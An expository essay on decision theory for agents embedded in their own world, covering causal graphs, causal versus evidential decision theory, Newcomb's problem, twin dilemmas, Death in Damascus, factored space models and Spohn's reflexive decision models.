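# Alternatives to causal graphs for agents that must reason about themselves

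## Causal graphs, decisions and agents inside their own world

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most versions compare acts by what would happen if the agent performed each one. A common way to work this out is with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. The agent's decision is one variable in the diagram. To evaluate an act, the theorist sets that variable directly, follows the arrows forward to work out the effects, and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged.

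Causal graphs work well for a doctor choosing between two drugs. They are harder to use when the agent's world contains a copy of the agent, a prediction of its choice or a model of its reasoning, because it is then unclear which parts of the world should stay fixed while the choice varies. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several extensions of causal graphs for such cases, and some have proposed doing without the graphs. They test their proposals on a few short puzzles, the oldest of which was published in 1969.

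### Agents outside and inside their environment

Most formal models of choice place the agent outside the thing it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and gives the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, is also dualistic. It weighs every computable environment it might be in, but AIXI itself is uncomputable and so could not occur in any of them.

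Demski and Garrabrant's second character, Emmy, acts in real life, inside the environment she is trying to improve, and is made of the same material. She has no function to feed inputs into. Her choice of action is itself a fact about the environment, and since she only ever takes one action, it is hard to say what it means for that action to be better than the others. An *embedded agent*, like Emmy, is part of the world it reasons about, so its model of the world must include itself. Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of such agents. They lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to those of everything else. These properties are related. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent may contain other copies of it, in which case its decisions no longer reach the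 world through a single channel.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, make much the same distinction, between dualistic and "physicalistic" models. They point out that an agent inside the world can view its act both as the output it selects and as a consequence of how the world already is, so the act is a means of changing the world and also evidence about it. For example, looking at cat pictures online may be a way to procrastinate and also a sign of bad air in the room.

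A decision problem is self-referential when something in the world depends on how the agent decides, such as a forecast built by studying her reasoning or a second machine running her program. The evidence described above does not meet this condition, because bad air does not depend on how anyone reasons about cat pictures. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) emphasize this difference in *Functional Decision Theory*. They contrast a predictor, who builds an accurate model of the agent to work out what she will do, with an imaginary lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. Both produce a correlation between the agent's act and something she cares about, but only the predictor's output depends on how she reasons. Mild forms of prediction are common. Everitt and colleagues mention spouses who guess at each other's faithfulness and employers who judge whether an applicant is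 trustworthy, rarely with perfect accuracy but often well above chance.

### Causal graphs, equations and interventions

A case with three variables is enough to show how causal graphs work. In the toxoplasmosis problem, which Everitt and colleagues use as a stand-in for the older smoking case, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also gives them uncomfortable side effects. Someone hands you a kitten. Let T be 1 if you carry the parasite, K be 1 if you pet the kitten and I be 1 if you suffer the side effects. The causal graph is

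K ← T → I

A *causal graph* is a directed graph whose arrows represent direct causal influence between variables. It has no cycles, so following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. An arrow from T to K means, roughly, that T makes a difference to K through a process that involves no other variable in the graph. Whether an influence counts as direct therefore depends on which variables the graph includes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) points out. For example, adding a variable for a chemical in the brain may replace the arrow from T to K with one arrow from T to the chemical and another from the chemical to K.

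The graph shows what depends on what, but not how. A *structural causal model* supplies the rest. It is a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes and an independent background variable, which stands for everything the model leaves out. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) gives the general form as an assignment, which with N for the background variable is

X := f(direct causes of X, N)

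The sign := means that T fixes K and not the reverse, even where the equation could be solved for T. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in five carries the parasite, that K equals T in 80% of cases and takes the opposite value otherwise, and that I equals T in 90% of cases.

Petting and illness are then correlated. Half of those who pet the kitten fall ill, compared with about 15% of those who don't. But 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers fall ill, whether or not they pet it. Two variables are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once you know the third, learning one gives you no more information about the other. Here K and I are dependent, but conditionally independent given T.

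*D-separation* is the rule for reading such facts off the graph without any arithmetic. It applies to two variables and a set of other variables whose values we know. A path between the two variables can follow arrows in either direction. A known variable blocks any path that runs through it, unless it is a collider on that path, meaning a variable at which two arrows meet head to head. A collider blocks the path as long as we know neither it nor anything downstream of it. If every path is blocked, the known set d-separates the two variables, and they are independent given that set in any distribution that the equations produce from independent background variables. In the kitten graph, the only path between K and I runs through T, which is not a collider, so knowing T blocks it. A smoke alarm that sounds for burnt toast or for a failing battery is an example of a collider. The toast and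 the battery are independent, but someone who hears the alarm and finds no burnt toast should suspect the battery.

Independence does not settle the direction of the arrows. The chain K → T → I, in which petting kittens gives people the parasite, implies the same independence as the graph above, and with suitable equations it could produce exactly the same statistics. The two graphs come apart under an *intervention*, which sets a variable from outside, cuts the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the model as it was. Judea Pearl's notation for this is the do-operator. To compute do(K = 1), delete the equation for K, write K := 1 in its place and solve the remaining equations. In terms of probabilities, the factor P(K | T) drops out of the product and the other factors stay:

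P(T, I | do(K = 1)) = P(T) × P(I | T)

With the invented numbers, the probability of illness under do(K = 1) is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. It is also 26% under do(K = 0), because forcing people to pet kittens, or forbidding it, does not change who carries the parasite. On the rival graph, where petting causes infection, do(K = 1) would raise the risk to 50%. A randomised trial is an attempt to carry out such an intervention in practice. A coin flip decides who gets the kitten, so the usual causes of petting no longer affect who pets one.

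### Two ways to value an act

Suppose you enjoy petting kittens and dislike being ill. The two main schools of decision theory disagree about which figure, 50% or 26%, you should use when deciding whether to pet one. Let U be utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and E be expected value, the probability-weighted average.

- *Causal decision theory* (CDT): choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(a)], the best expected result when the act is set by intervention.
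- *Evidential decision theory* (EDT): choose the act a with the highest E[U | a], the best expected result given the news that you perform it.

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), both formulas also condition on anything the agent has observed before choosing. The formulas differ only in how they weight each state of the world s that the act does not causally affect, such as the presence of the parasite. An evidential theorist weights it by P(s | a), and a causal theorist weights it by P(s). So the causal theorist pets the kitten, while the evidential theorist leaves it alone if the illness is bad enough.

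Everitt and colleagues present each side's argument for its own weights. The causal theorist holds that an act under my direct control should not change my opinion about things it cannot influence. The evidential theorist replies that if people with the parasite are more likely to pet the kitten, then petting it is evidence of having the parasite, whatever causes what. Neither side makes a logical error, but they disagree about what the "if" in "what would happen if I did this" should mean.

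CDT is older than its graphical form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed the central idea in a 1972 letter to David Lewis, using the probabilities of subjunctive conditionals ("if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been..."). Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in 1978. Later versions by Lewis and Brian Skyrms build the causal facts into the states of the world. All these versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold. The do-operator expresses the same idea as a calculation on a graph.

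### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the first of the test problems, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if the prediction was one-boxing or left the box empty if the prediction was two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

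| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

For EDT the weights come from the predictor's record:

E[U | one box] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

E[U | both boxes] = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box. For CDT, let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. The usual causal graph has the same fork as the kitten case, with the agent's predisposition as a common cause of her act and of the prediction. Intervening on the act cuts the arrow from the predisposition, so p stays the same whichever act she considers:

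E[U | do(one box)] = p × $1,000,000

E[U | do(both boxes)] = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p. One point in dispute is whether a plain common cause adequately represents a predictor who models the agent.

The causal calculation uses dominance reasoning, in which an agent chooses an act because it does better than the other in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this can fail with the example of a student who decides not to study because he will either pass his exam or fail it, and studying is wasted effort in both cases. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Causal theorists hold that dominance reasoning is sound when the act has no causal influence on the states, as in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the boxes are already fixed.

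EDT and CDT can conflict even if the predictor is much less than 99% accurate. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that they conflict once its accuracy exceeds 0.5005. A more important condition, which most statements of the problem leave implicit, is that nothing the agent knows about herself may change how accurate she should take the predictor to be, given her choice. Neal illustrates a violation with a story by other writers, in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. She can no longer infer from the oracle's good record what she would find if she took one box, so EDT and CDT no longer conflict.

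Philosophers remain divided. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of 931 philosophers favoured two-boxing, 21.3% favoured one-boxing, and almost half favoured neither. One-boxers point out that people who reason as they do tend to end up as millionaires. Causal theorists usually answer that the set-up rewards irrationality. They can grant that it would be wise to become disposed to one-box before the predictor makes her forecast, and still deny that one-boxing is rational once the boxes are in place.

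Neal sides with the two-boxers, with one exception that is directly relevant to embedded agents. He argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts in detail. If the simulated person is conscious, as a functionalist would hold, then someone deliberating in front of the boxes cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Her choice may then cause the predictor to fill the box, so CDT favours taking only one. The argument depends on a contested view of consciousness. It also does not apply to predictors who rely on questionnaires and statistics, and Neal thinks two-boxing is correct in those cases.

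### Transparent Newcomb and the twin prisoner's dilemma

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing it full, would leave behind the $1,000 in the first. The agent finds both boxes full and must decide whether to take both.

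The amounts are the same as before, but the causal graph has an extra arrow from the contents of the box to the agent's act, because she sees the contents before she chooses. The prediction now concerns part of her *decision rule*, the mapping from what she observes to what she does, rather than her single act. Even if she faces an empty box, it is empty because of what she would have done had it been full. The conditional wording also matters because a contrary agent who took both boxes when the second was full and one box when it was empty would make every possible forecast of the act itself wrong, as Neal observes.

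The twin prisoner's dilemma replaces the predictor with a copy. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other reasons in exactly the same way. MacDermott and colleagues state the problem for two programs with identical source code, where the agent's only means of finding out what the code does is to decide. With the amounts that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the payoffs are:

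| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | Agent $1,000,000, twin $1,000,000 | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | Agent $1,000, twin $1,000 |

The agent's payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with cooperation in place of one-boxing and the twin's act in place of the prediction. Lewis remarked on the likeness in 1979, and many philosophers treat the two as the same problem. But the causal structure is different. The two acts match because the same reasoning takes place twice, with no prediction involved and no need for either act to come first. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether Emmy, if another robot has had the same experiences and runs the same code, should decide as though she controlled both. They note that the answer seems to depend on where she draws the boundary around herself, which an ordinary causal graph fixes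 in advance.

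## Where standard causal graphs fail when the agent is in the model

Causal graphs have several separate problems with embedded agents. A copy of the computation that produces the agent's act may run somewhere else. When variables have exact mathematical relations, there may be no graph that fits their probabilities. An agent who responds to a prediction of her own act seems to create a loop, which a causal graph does not allow. And if the laws of nature are deterministic, she could not have acted differently unless something else had been different too. Causal theorists have answers to some of these problems, and how good those answers are depends largely on how the prediction or copy is produced.

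### Acts that the world computes twice

An intervention needs a single variable to act on. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, doubt that an accurate model of an embedded agent would contain one for the agent's act. In such a model, the act arises from transistors or neurons that obey the same laws as everything around them. A theorist can draw a boundary around some of these parts and call their output "the act", but it is hard to know where to draw it if, say, the agent runs on several machines. The simplification may also leave out something important. In the paper's example, an agent might overheat because some acts take more computation than others, and a graph without the individual transistors may be unable to represent this side effect. Soares and Fallenstein think it plausible that some graphical model could capture such cases, but do not find it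 obvious how.

Suppose the theorist settles on a node for the act anyway. In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical deterministic programs get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If they differ, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. The graph has one node for each program's act and no arrow between them. Let p be the probability that the other program cooperates. Intervening on the agent's act leaves p alone, so

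E[U | do(cooperate)] = p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

E[U | do(defect)] = p × 3 + (1 − p) × 1 = 2p + 1

Defection has an expected payoff 1 higher than cooperation for every p. But the payoffs 0 and 3 cannot occur, because they require one deterministic program to give two different outputs on the same input. The programs will get either 2 each or 1 each. Adding a node for the shared source code, with arrows to both acts, does not help, because intervening on the agent's act cuts the arrow from the code to that act but leaves the arrow to the other program's act in place.

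Yudkowsky and Soares use the term "impossible interventions" for interventions that change an agent's action but leave an accurate model of her unchanged. They compare the agent and the model to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If a cosmic ray struck one calculator, its display might change while the other still showed 7336. An intervention on one display describes that sort of event. If the sum itself came out differently, both displays would change. On their view, an agent who wonders what would happen if she decided to cooperate is asking about the second case, in which the model's output changes along with her action, but CDT evaluates the first, in which only her action changes.

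The same thing happens with a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem. Carl, their example of an agent who follows CDT, takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. When asked what would have happened if he had taken one box, he says he would have left with nothing. In his hypothetical, a predictor he knows to be perfect makes a mistake on this one occasion.

Yudkowsky and Soares use another problem, Death in Damascus, to argue that such hypotheticals do more damage than causal theorists usually admit. An agent in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. Death goes wherever his appointment book sends him, and the book rests on a perfect prediction of where she will be. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. Since she will die in either city, she should stay and save the $1,000. Carl, however, holds Death's location fixed while he varies his own.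 If he expects to stay, he expects Death in Damascus and prefers Aleppo. Once he expects to flee, he prefers Damascus. The philosopher James Joyce suggests that such an agent should settle on beliefs that leave him indifferent. With q for the probability that Death is in Damascus,

E[U | do(stay)] = (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

E[U | do(flee)] = q × $1,000,000

The two options are equal at q = 0.5005, where each appears to be worth $500,500. Carl then picks a city by some procedure that Death can predict but he cannot. He believes he will certainly die, yet he values his options as if he had about an even chance of living. Someone offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. Tossing it would give him a 50% chance of survival. Carl calculates that the coin is worth $500,500, no more than the options he already has, so he refuses to pay the dollar.

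Gibbard and Harper, who made the story well known in decision theory, accept the instability. They hold that any reason the man has for thinking he will go to one city is a reason for thinking he would live longer in the other. Two-boxers can also defend the kind of hypothetical that Carl uses. Neal repeats Nozick's argument about a friend who can see into the opaque box from behind. Whatever she sees, she would want you to take both boxes, since she compares your options with the contents held fixed, as in an intervention. Neal also refuses to consider a perfect predictor, because he does not see how one could exist or how a participant could be certain of facing one.

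If the predictor sometimes errs, a hypothetical in which she errs is merely improbable, so the charge of impossibility applies only to exact copies and infallible predictors. A weaker objection is that CDT still recommends defection against an opponent who matches your act 90% of the time, even though the payoffs above then average 1.8 for those who cooperate and 1.2 for those who defect. Soares and Fallenstein think it prudent to cooperate in this case. Since the intervention here describes a possible world, the disagreement is about whether a dependence that runs through shared reasoning should survive the intervention.

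### Probabilities that no graph fits

Researchers can test a causal graph against data by using d-separation to work out which variables should be independent. They usually assume the Markov condition, that variables d-separated in the graph are independent in the probabilities, and its converse, *faithfulness*, that variables independent in the probabilities are d-separated in the graph. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows that generally no graph meets both conditions when some variables are exact functions of others.

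In their example X is a list of numbers, Y is the mean of the list, and Z is Y plus some independent noise. For instance, X might be (2, 4), which makes Y equal to 3, and a coin toss might then add or subtract 1 to give Z. Three facts hold:

1. Z is independent of X given Y. Once you know that the mean is 3, it does not help you predict Z to learn that the list was (2, 4) and not (1, 5).
2. Z is independent of Y given X. The list fixes the mean, so there is nothing left to learn about Y.
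3. Z is not independent of X and Y taken together. Lists with higher means tend to go with higher values of Z.

The natural graph is X → Y → Z. It shows the first fact, because Y blocks the only path from X to Z. It does not show the second, because an arrow joins Y directly to Z and knowing X cannot block it. The graph Y ← X → Z shows the second fact, because X blocks the path between Y and Z, but it does not show the first, because an arrow joins X directly to Z.

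No other graph does better, because d-separation obeys a rule called the intersection axiom. For any variables A, B and C, if C d-separates A from B, and B d-separates A from C, then A is d-separated from B and C together even when nothing is known. Suppose instead that, with nothing known, an unblocked path led from A to B or C. The path could contain no collider, because a collider blocks a path unless it or something downstream of it is known. If the path reaches B first, then C does not lie on the stretch from A to B, so learning C cannot block that stretch, and C fails to d-separate A from B. If it reaches C first, then B fails to d-separate A from C for the same reason.

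Let A be Z, B be X and C be Y. A graph that showed the first two facts would satisfy both premises of the axiom, so it would also have to show Z as independent of X and Y together, which contradicts the third fact. The probabilities can break the axiom because the exact relation makes some combinations of values impossible, such as the list (2, 4) with a mean of 5. A refinement called D-separation, with a capital D, allows for variables that are exact functions of their parents, but according to Garrabrant and colleagues it does not cover this case either.

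Such relations are common in embedded agents. Garrabrant and colleagues mention computer programs and descriptions of one system at two levels of detail, such as the temperature of a gas and the energies of its particles. "The agent cooperates" is likewise a coarse description of what many transistors are doing. Intervening on such variables can also produce contradictions. Under do(Y = 5), the list would stay at (2, 4) while its mean became 5, which is impossible in the same way as one program giving two different outputs.

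Newcomb's problem can take the same form. Suppose the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program, and a careless assistant then fills the box wrongly 1% of the time. Let X be the program, Y the act it outputs and Z the contents of the box. Given the act, the program tells you nothing more about the box, and given the program, neither does the act. The independences therefore cannot decide between these two graphs:

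program → act → box

act ← program → box

CDT recommends one-boxing under the first graph, where an intervention on the act changes the contents of the box, and two-boxing under the second, where it does not. The first graph cannot describe the physical causes, because the assistant filled the box before the agent acted. But one cannot tell from the statistics which graph to use.

This failure is narrower than the problem of impossible interventions. Someone who already knows the equations for X, Y and Z can still calculate with them. Only the two-way correspondence between the graph and the independences fails, and Garrabrant and colleagues restore it by replacing the graph with a factored set.

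### An agent who sees the prediction

Suppose the predictor in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent sees into both boxes, forecasts the act itself. Let B be 1 if the second box is full and 0 if it is empty, and let A be 1 if the agent takes only that box and 0 if she takes both. An accurate predictor makes B equal to A, and the agent's decision rule makes A depend on B, so a graph with both arrows contains a cycle.

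There are four decision rules she might follow.

| Decision rule | Equation for A | Outcomes consistent with B = A |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | A = 1 | Full box, one box taken |
| Always take both boxes | A = 0 | Empty box, both taken |
| Take one box only if the second is full | A = B | Both of the above |
| Take one box only if the second is empty | A = 1 − B | None |

The last row describes the contrary agent, who makes every forecast wrong because the equations B = A and A = 1 − B have no common solution. The equations in the third row have two solutions, and as Neal notes, the predictor will be right whatever she predicts. He considers the transparent scenarios "not entirely coherent" for reasons like these.

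A theorist can remove the cycle by dropping the arrow from act to prediction and making the agent's decision rule a common cause of both. This fits the order of events, since the prediction comes first and influences the act through the box, and no influence runs back in time. But the problem returns in another form. For the contrary agent, no forecast based on the rule would match the act, so the graph is inconsistent with the stipulation that the predictor is accurate. For the agent in the third row, two predictions would be equally accurate, so the model needs some further fact to determine which one the predictor makes. Drescher's wording avoids both difficulties because his predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and her rule always determines one answer to that.

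Carl's problem in Damascus is also a loop, but between his beliefs and his choice. What he expects to do affects which act looks best, which in turn affects what he expects to do. Neal examines this kind of instability in a variant of Newcomb's problem where the participant must also bet on whether the predictor was right. He imagines an agent who follows CDT and can keep switching her choice with a button until a hidden timer runs out. Her final choice depends on exactly when she last pressed the button, so it is effectively random, and no predictor who relied on ordinary statistics could forecast it. Neal concludes that this variant could arise only if the predictor simulated her thoughts in detail. He leaves open whether the argument extends to the other unstable problems raised against CDT. If it did, those problems would be weaker objections to CDT when the predictor relies on ordinary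 statistics, but not when the predictor can run the agent's source code.

### Choosing otherwise in a deterministic world

Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, uses an example from Frank Jackson to show that the truth of a counterfactual depends on what one holds fixed. Someone stands on a roof with no safety net below. It seems true that if she jumped, she would die. But she might reply that she has no death wish, so if she jumped, there would be a net. The causal reading, which CDT relies on, holds fixed whatever the supposed act does not causally influence. Interventions on a causal graph are one way to make that reading precise.

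Determinism makes it hard to hold all of this fixed at once. Laws are deterministic, in Gallow's sense, if any two possible worlds that obey them differ only when their initial conditions differ. He calls any violation of the actual laws a miracle. Suppose that in such a world you choose option a. Four claims then look plausible:

1. If you hadn't chosen a, there would not have been a miracle.
2. If you hadn't chosen a, the initial conditions of the universe would not have been different.
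3. If you hadn't chosen a, something that is in fact true would have been false.
4. If each of two things would have been so, then anything that necessarily follows from them together would have been so as well.

These claims cannot all be true. By the first two, if you had chosen otherwise, the laws would still have held and the initial conditions would have been the same. But the laws and the initial conditions together entail every truth about the world, including that you choose a. So by the fourth claim, if you had chosen otherwise, you would still have chosen a, which contradicts the third.

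Lewis gives up the first claim. He thinks that if you had chosen differently, there would have been a small miracle, and only the very recent past would have been different. Cian Dorr gives up the second, and holds that the past would have been different all the way back to the beginning of the universe. One could also deny the third claim, but then nothing would depend on your choice, and all your options would always have the same expected utility. Some philosophers who think determinism is incompatible with free choice might welcome that, since on their view there is no point in deliberating about what you are determined not to do. Gallow answers that scientific explanations need counterfactuals too, and we can explain events in a deterministic world whether or not anyone in it is free.

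Each of the first two options leads CDT into trouble over a bet. Gallow adapts the bets from Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT. In one of them you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that there are never any miracles, and you must choose between these payoffs:

| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Suppose you are certain that the laws of nature hold, and you must choose between two bets. Bet a pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet b pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. You should obviously take a, but causal decision theory (CDT) recommends b if it uses Lewis's counterfactuals, which imply that there would be a miracle if you chose differently than you are going to. If you are going to take a, you will get $10, but you would get $11 if you took b instead. If you are going to take b, you will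 get $1, but you would get nothing if you took a instead. Bet b looks better either way, although you are certain that it will pay only $1. Dorr's counterfactuals give the same bad result in a second bet, with the same payoffs, on whether the initial conditions were what you know them to have been.

Kment and others have replied to versions of the puzzle by allowing that the actual laws could still be laws in a world where something violates them. This makes the miracle easier to accept but doesn't change the bet, because Gallow defines a miracle as a violation of the actual laws, whether or not they are still laws in that world. Other philosophers amend CDT, deny that the bets are genuine decisions, or distrust our judgements about such strange cases.

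A structural causal model gives the sensible answer to both bets. If we add a variable for whether a miracle occurs, or for the initial conditions, no arrow leads to it from your choice. It therefore keeps its value under an intervention, and bet a pays $10 against $1 for bet b. But no possible world combines the actual laws and the actual past with a different act. Gallow's own theory of counterfactuals still allows that if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the initial conditions would have been the same. Since he also thinks that denying the third claim only makes matters worse, he has to give up the fourth. Defending the intervention this way means we can no longer freely combine two things that would have been so and draw conclusions from the pair.

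Soares and Fallenstein raise the same puzzle, without relying on the history of the universe, for a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. The program will select exactly one act, so it is unclear which other acts it "could have taken" or what the world would be like if it had. EDT also has this problem, because a sufficiently accurate model gives the other acts probability zero, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. Making the program uncertain about itself only partly helps. Suppose it would take the best act only if cosmic rays had damaged it. Taking that act would then be evidence of damage, and an evidential calculation might count this against the act.

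### When an intervention is the right model

Interventions can still be useful for decisions. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that statistics, economics and game theory all use causal reasoning, under names such as "potential outcomes". They also describe a case in which CDT is right about the twins. Suppose a programmer can change the agent's code after someone has copied it but before it acts. She should make it defect, because her change affects only one of the two programs, and cutting the arrows represents that correctly. If she writes the code before anyone copies it, her choice affects both programs, and she should make it cooperate. The agent cannot alter one copy from outside, and the dispute is over which of these two programmers it should reason like.

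Neal gives different answers to Newcomb's problem depending on how the predictor works. His statistical predictor could exist today. She sorts participants into categories, using facts such as where they were born, whether they have studied philosophy and how tall they are, and she knows how often people in each category take one box. In Neal's example, a town's Norwegians and Italians have different churches, books and diets. Some of these differences may influence how they reason about the boxes, and the predictor may have access to library records or bowling scores. Your choice and her prediction are related because the same background influenced you and the earlier participants in her data. In a causal graph, the choice and the prediction have common causes, but no arrow runs from your choice to the box, so intervening on your choice correctly leaves the box's contents unchanged.

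Neal supports two-boxing in this case by considering a simpler problem, in which the predictor makes one prediction for everybody, based on what most of the population would do. A participant who sees herself as typical will still take her own choice as evidence about the box. But if anyone finds the million, everyone does, and those who take both boxes always leave $1,000 richer than those who take one. Neal argues that if you knew the exact causal links between your choice and the prediction, you should take both boxes whatever the links were, so you should also take both when you don't know them. Ahmed rejects this step. He says the agent's act is a sign of what is in the box before she learns about the links but not afterwards, so these are different problems and may have different answers.

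If the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts, the causal structure changes, because an arrow now runs from the simulated decision to the box. Neal puts a figure on his argument for one-boxing in this case. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the real participant or the simulation, and want the real participant to be rich in either case. The causal advantage of taking one box is then

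½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

Neal allows the two decisions to differ, which the impossible-intervention argument rules out. He calculates that if the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority, the participant does best to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983 and both otherwise. The expected payoff is then eight cents more than a million dollars. This gain requires the instances to randomise separately, so that one can take both boxes while the others take one.

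Deterministic programs cannot differ in that way, and they fit neither of Neal's two main cases well. A predictor who runs a copy of a program is not relying on statistics about similar programs, and the copy may not be conscious, in which case it cannot wonder whether it is the original. Neal says that such a predictor could easily be perfectly accurate if the participant were an artificial intelligence on an ordinary digital computer in an artificial environment. He sets this case aside as a different problem from the human one, and says the correct decision may differ.

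## Reflexive decision models, in which the decision situation is itself a cause

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates acts by intervention, so it disregards whatever causes the agent to act. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn defended this treatment, and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, for more than two decades. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn, 2012), he still accepts CDT but argues that causal theorists should take one box, because the usual graph of the problem leaves out the agent's own state of mind.

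### Adding the cause of the act

An ordinary decision model, as Spohn describes it, has two kinds of variable. Action variables are under the agent's control, and occurrence variables cover everything else that matters to the outcome. No arrow leads into an action variable, and the model gives it no probability. The agent chooses by comparing what each act would lead to, and her estimate of how likely she is to perform it plays no part in that comparison. For Newcomb's problem the graph is

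act → money ← prediction

No arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. If there were such an arrow, nobody would dispute that taking one box is better, but the arrow would seem to mean that the act influences an earlier event. Spohn rejects backward causation as absurd but still thinks the arrow belongs in the graph. He derives it from a larger graph in which every arrow runs forward in time.

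The larger graph includes the causes of the act. People can think about why they act as they do, just as they think about why others do. Spohn takes the cause of a rational act to be the agent's decision situation, the whole complex of beliefs, desires and intentions that ends in her decision. A *reflexive decision model* represents this complex with a variable of its own, called a decision node, and draws an arrow from it to the act. The decision node can have other effects too. For instance, people's intentions often show in their faces and gestures. In Newcomb's problem, Spohn supposes that the agent's decision situation influences the prediction, presumably because the predictor has observed how consistently rational she is:

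act ← decision situation → prediction

The act and the prediction both still have arrows to the money. This graph requires the agent to have decided before the predictor makes the forecast.

The philosopher Ellery Eells, who began this kind of modelling in 1982, drew a different graph. In his version, some unknown factor X influences both the prediction and the decision situation:

prediction ← X → decision situation → act

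Eells argued that an agent knows her own decision situation and therefore learns nothing more about X or the prediction from her act. He concluded that she should take both boxes. Spohn accepts this conclusion for Eells's graph but suggests that the common cause could be the decision situation itself.

Spohn illustrates the difference with smoking. If smoking is harmless but a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, someone who wants to smoke should go ahead, just as a causal theorist pets the kitten. But if the desire itself causes cancer, by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person who knew this would not have the desire, and so would not smoke.

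### From the larger graph to the agent's choice

To find the best act, Spohn converts the reflexive graph into an ordinary decision model in two steps.

1. *Reduction* removes the decision node and draws new arrows to replace the connections that ran through it. Any cause of the decision situation gets an arrow to each of its effects. The act also gets an arrow to every other effect of the decision situation, even to effects that came before the act.
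2. *Truncation* deletes all arrows that now lead into the act, as an intervention would.

In Newcomb's problem, reduction replaces the fork with an arrow from the act to the prediction. There are no arrows into the act, so truncation changes nothing. The agent is left with

act → prediction → money

and a direct arrow from the act to the money. The two acts then have the same expected values as in evidential decision theory (EDT), so she should take one box. Spohn calls the arrow from act to prediction a "shadow arrow". It is what remains of the common cause once the decision node is gone, and does not mean that the act influences the prediction.

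The same two steps give a different result for Eells's graph. Reduction adds an arrow from X to the act and truncation removes it, which leaves nothing connecting the act to the prediction. This is why Spohn does not regard his view as a form of EDT. He counts a correlation between the act and something else only if the decision situation itself produces the correlation.

The direction of the shadow arrow determines whether the agent takes one box or both. When Spohn removes a common cause from an ordinary causal graph, the new arrow runs from the earlier effect to the later one. Here that arrow would run from the prediction to the act, truncation would delete it, and the agent would take both boxes. Spohn makes an exception and draws the arrow from the act to the prediction. He argues that if a side effect came after the act, its arrow would run from the act and survive truncation. The timing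 of a side effect makes no difference to the causal structure, so he concludes that early and late side effects should both keep their arrows.

A two-boxer can also treat early and late side effects alike by giving neither an arrow. Reversing the order of the steps has this result, because truncation cuts the arrow from the decision situation to the act, and removing the decision node afterwards creates no link between the act and the prediction. Spohn objects that this loses the information that the act and the prediction had a common cause. But the original dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers was about whether the agent should use that information in choosing an act.

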